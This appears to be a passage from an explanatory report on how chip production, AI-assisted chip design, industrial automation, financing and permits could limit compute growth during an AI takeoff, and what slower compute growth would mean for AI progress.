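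Power for data centres was the most common limit on expansion in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS finds that chip production became the tighter limit in 2026. TSMC and the main memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic and lost money. This limited the supply of chips in 2026. The number of new chips that arrive during a takeoff will likewise depend largely on how much manufacturers invested several years earlier.

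Chipmakers have little spare capacity. TSMC's most heavily used advanced production lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its next generation of production through 2028, and all the output of a planned Arizona factory that TSMC had not begun building. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

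AI companies used to get around slow factory construction by outbidding phone makers for existing production, but there is less and less left to buy. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to logic. Memory makers can switch more of their ordinary production to AI, but a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Long-term contracts also tie up much of the remaining capacity.

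Epoch AI's rule of thumb in 2025 was that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch expected that, as a result, a company would first have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, and the company planned to triple it in 2026.

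### Designing better chips

Forethought distinguishes a feedback loop in which AI improves chip technology from one in which AI and robots produce more chips. Better chip designs could help sooner, because existing factories can make them.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best-known example. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom to run trained models. According to Huxiu, the design took about nine months to reach tape-out, when the finished plans go to the factory. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the typical development time in half. In November, OpenAI described how its models had improved some of the chip's circuits, and said it was applying the same approach to AMD chips.

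OpenAI has an interest in presenting this as a success, and nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. In an outside test, the best AI agent scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*, though ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI chip-design tools, had made the test difficult. Training data are also scarce because chip companies keep most real designs to themselves.

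Cutting design time from 18–24 months to nine months saves 9–15 months per chip. Instant design would save only nine more months, and the factory would still need time to make the chip.

A new design also doesn't speed up chips already in use. Suppose that halfway through a one-year takeoff, every factory switches to a design that does twice as much work for the same amount of silicon and memory. Without the new design, the world's compute would grow to 1.8 times its initial level in the first six months and 3.3 times by the end of the year. The new design doubles what the second half adds, from 1.5 to 3 times the initial level, so the year ends at 4.8 times. This is optimistic, since a design started at the beginning of the takeoff and finished in nine months would not reach the factory until the last quarter. Most of the new chips that arrive during a short takeoff would be ones people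 had started designing before it.

Epoch AI, like Dettmers, finds that chips have little left to gain from using less precise numbers.

### Building more factories and power plants

If AI could also do physical work, it might remove the shortage of factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots replaced all its workers. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and figures on the machines and buildings each one needs. He then uses a method devised by John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow by reinvesting its output.

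With 2017 production methods, output would double in about a year, or in well under two years counting construction delays. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the new factories.

These rates are extraordinary for a whole economy, but AI compute already grows faster because AI chips have used a small share of the world's factories, materials and electricity, and could take more from other industries. Once AI uses a large share of these resources, its supply of chips can't keep tripling each year unless the rest of industry grows quickly too. Full automation would therefore add little to chip growth in the first year and would mainly help to sustain it later.

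The start would also be slow, because today's economy has few robots and a limited supply of the machine tools to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Growth over the first four years averages only 19% a year. AI data centres could still get more power by outbidding other users, and each year's chips do about 40% more calculations per watt than the previous year's.

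Binder assumes that AI brings no new technology, so his estimate is cautious in one respect. An AI far more capable than human researchers might find much quicker ways to make chips. But it would first have to build and test new equipment, and a takeoff of a few months might be over by then.

### Paying for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues also model a loop in which AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more compute. For a single company, this can happen within months. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The company then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2.

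The deal only moved existing chips from xAI to Anthropic. The price of chip time also rose by about 30% in 2026, so some of AI companies' spending went to higher prices. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they somehow acquired all the rest, they would get a one-time five- to sevenfold increase in compute.

After that, they would depend on new production. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that investment would have to more than double each year for compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Four doublings would bring investment to about 16% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

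Growing rapidly is expensive. Anthropic's Colossus deal alone costs up to $15 billion a year, more than the company spent on compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure is close to $40 billion a year and growing fourfold annually. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $160 billion.

Whether the company can afford this depends on its revenue. Epoch AI considers the revenue growth of early 2026 almost certainly unsustainable, because tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold in a year. Getting compute quickly may cost extra, since Epoch AI thinks Anthropic might be paying a large premium for Colossus. In April, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of data centre capacity, which will arrive over several years.

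### Permission to build

Even a company with enough money may have to wait for permits. According to Epoch AI, US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, while building a chip factory in the US took about 2.5 years. Epoch AI expected these reviews to be less of an obstacle in the political climate of 2025. Companies can also start applying for permits before they have the funding.

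Slow permits would have little effect on a takeoff that began soon, since it would run mostly in data centres that already exist or are under construction. Permits could matter more if the takeoff took several years. Binder argues that if one state keeps robots out, the industry will build in a neighbouring state, and the same may be true of data centres. But finding another site, connecting it to the grid and getting new permits take time.

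### What slower growth would do to AI progress

If a lack of money, factories or permits slowed the growth of compute, AI would probably improve more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate by how much. They assume that METR's time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, depends on effective compute. They also assume that progress in algorithms depends on experiment compute, E, and on how efficient algorithms already are, A:

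rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiment compute helps. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

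Slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. At one doubling every seven months, a milestone two doublings away takes 14 months to reach, and one six doublings away takes 42. If the growth rate halves, they take 28 and 84 months, so the nearer milestone is delayed by 14 months and the further one by 42.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending plans, which implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. In *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025), one of the team, expects money to become a tighter limit than power or other physical constraints, because even the largest companies and states can't keep raising their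 spending indefinitely.

The forecast assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion, as its paper acknowledges. The formula doesn't include research labour, so a million AI researchers would add nothing without more experiments. The team also considered a version with human researchers, which gives the same result if their number grows at the same rate as compute. That condition would not hold for AI researchers, because better algorithms can increase their number and ability even when compute stops growing. Becker considers the model reasonable only until such an explosion becomes possible.

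More recent data fit the model poorly. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so under the model the time horizon should double about every six months when compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. But Tadepalli found that it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Anthropic's compute probably grew faster than OpenAI's, which may explain part of the gap. The rest might come from better training methods or from AI's help with research, in which case a shortage of chips would delay AI by less than the forecast implies.
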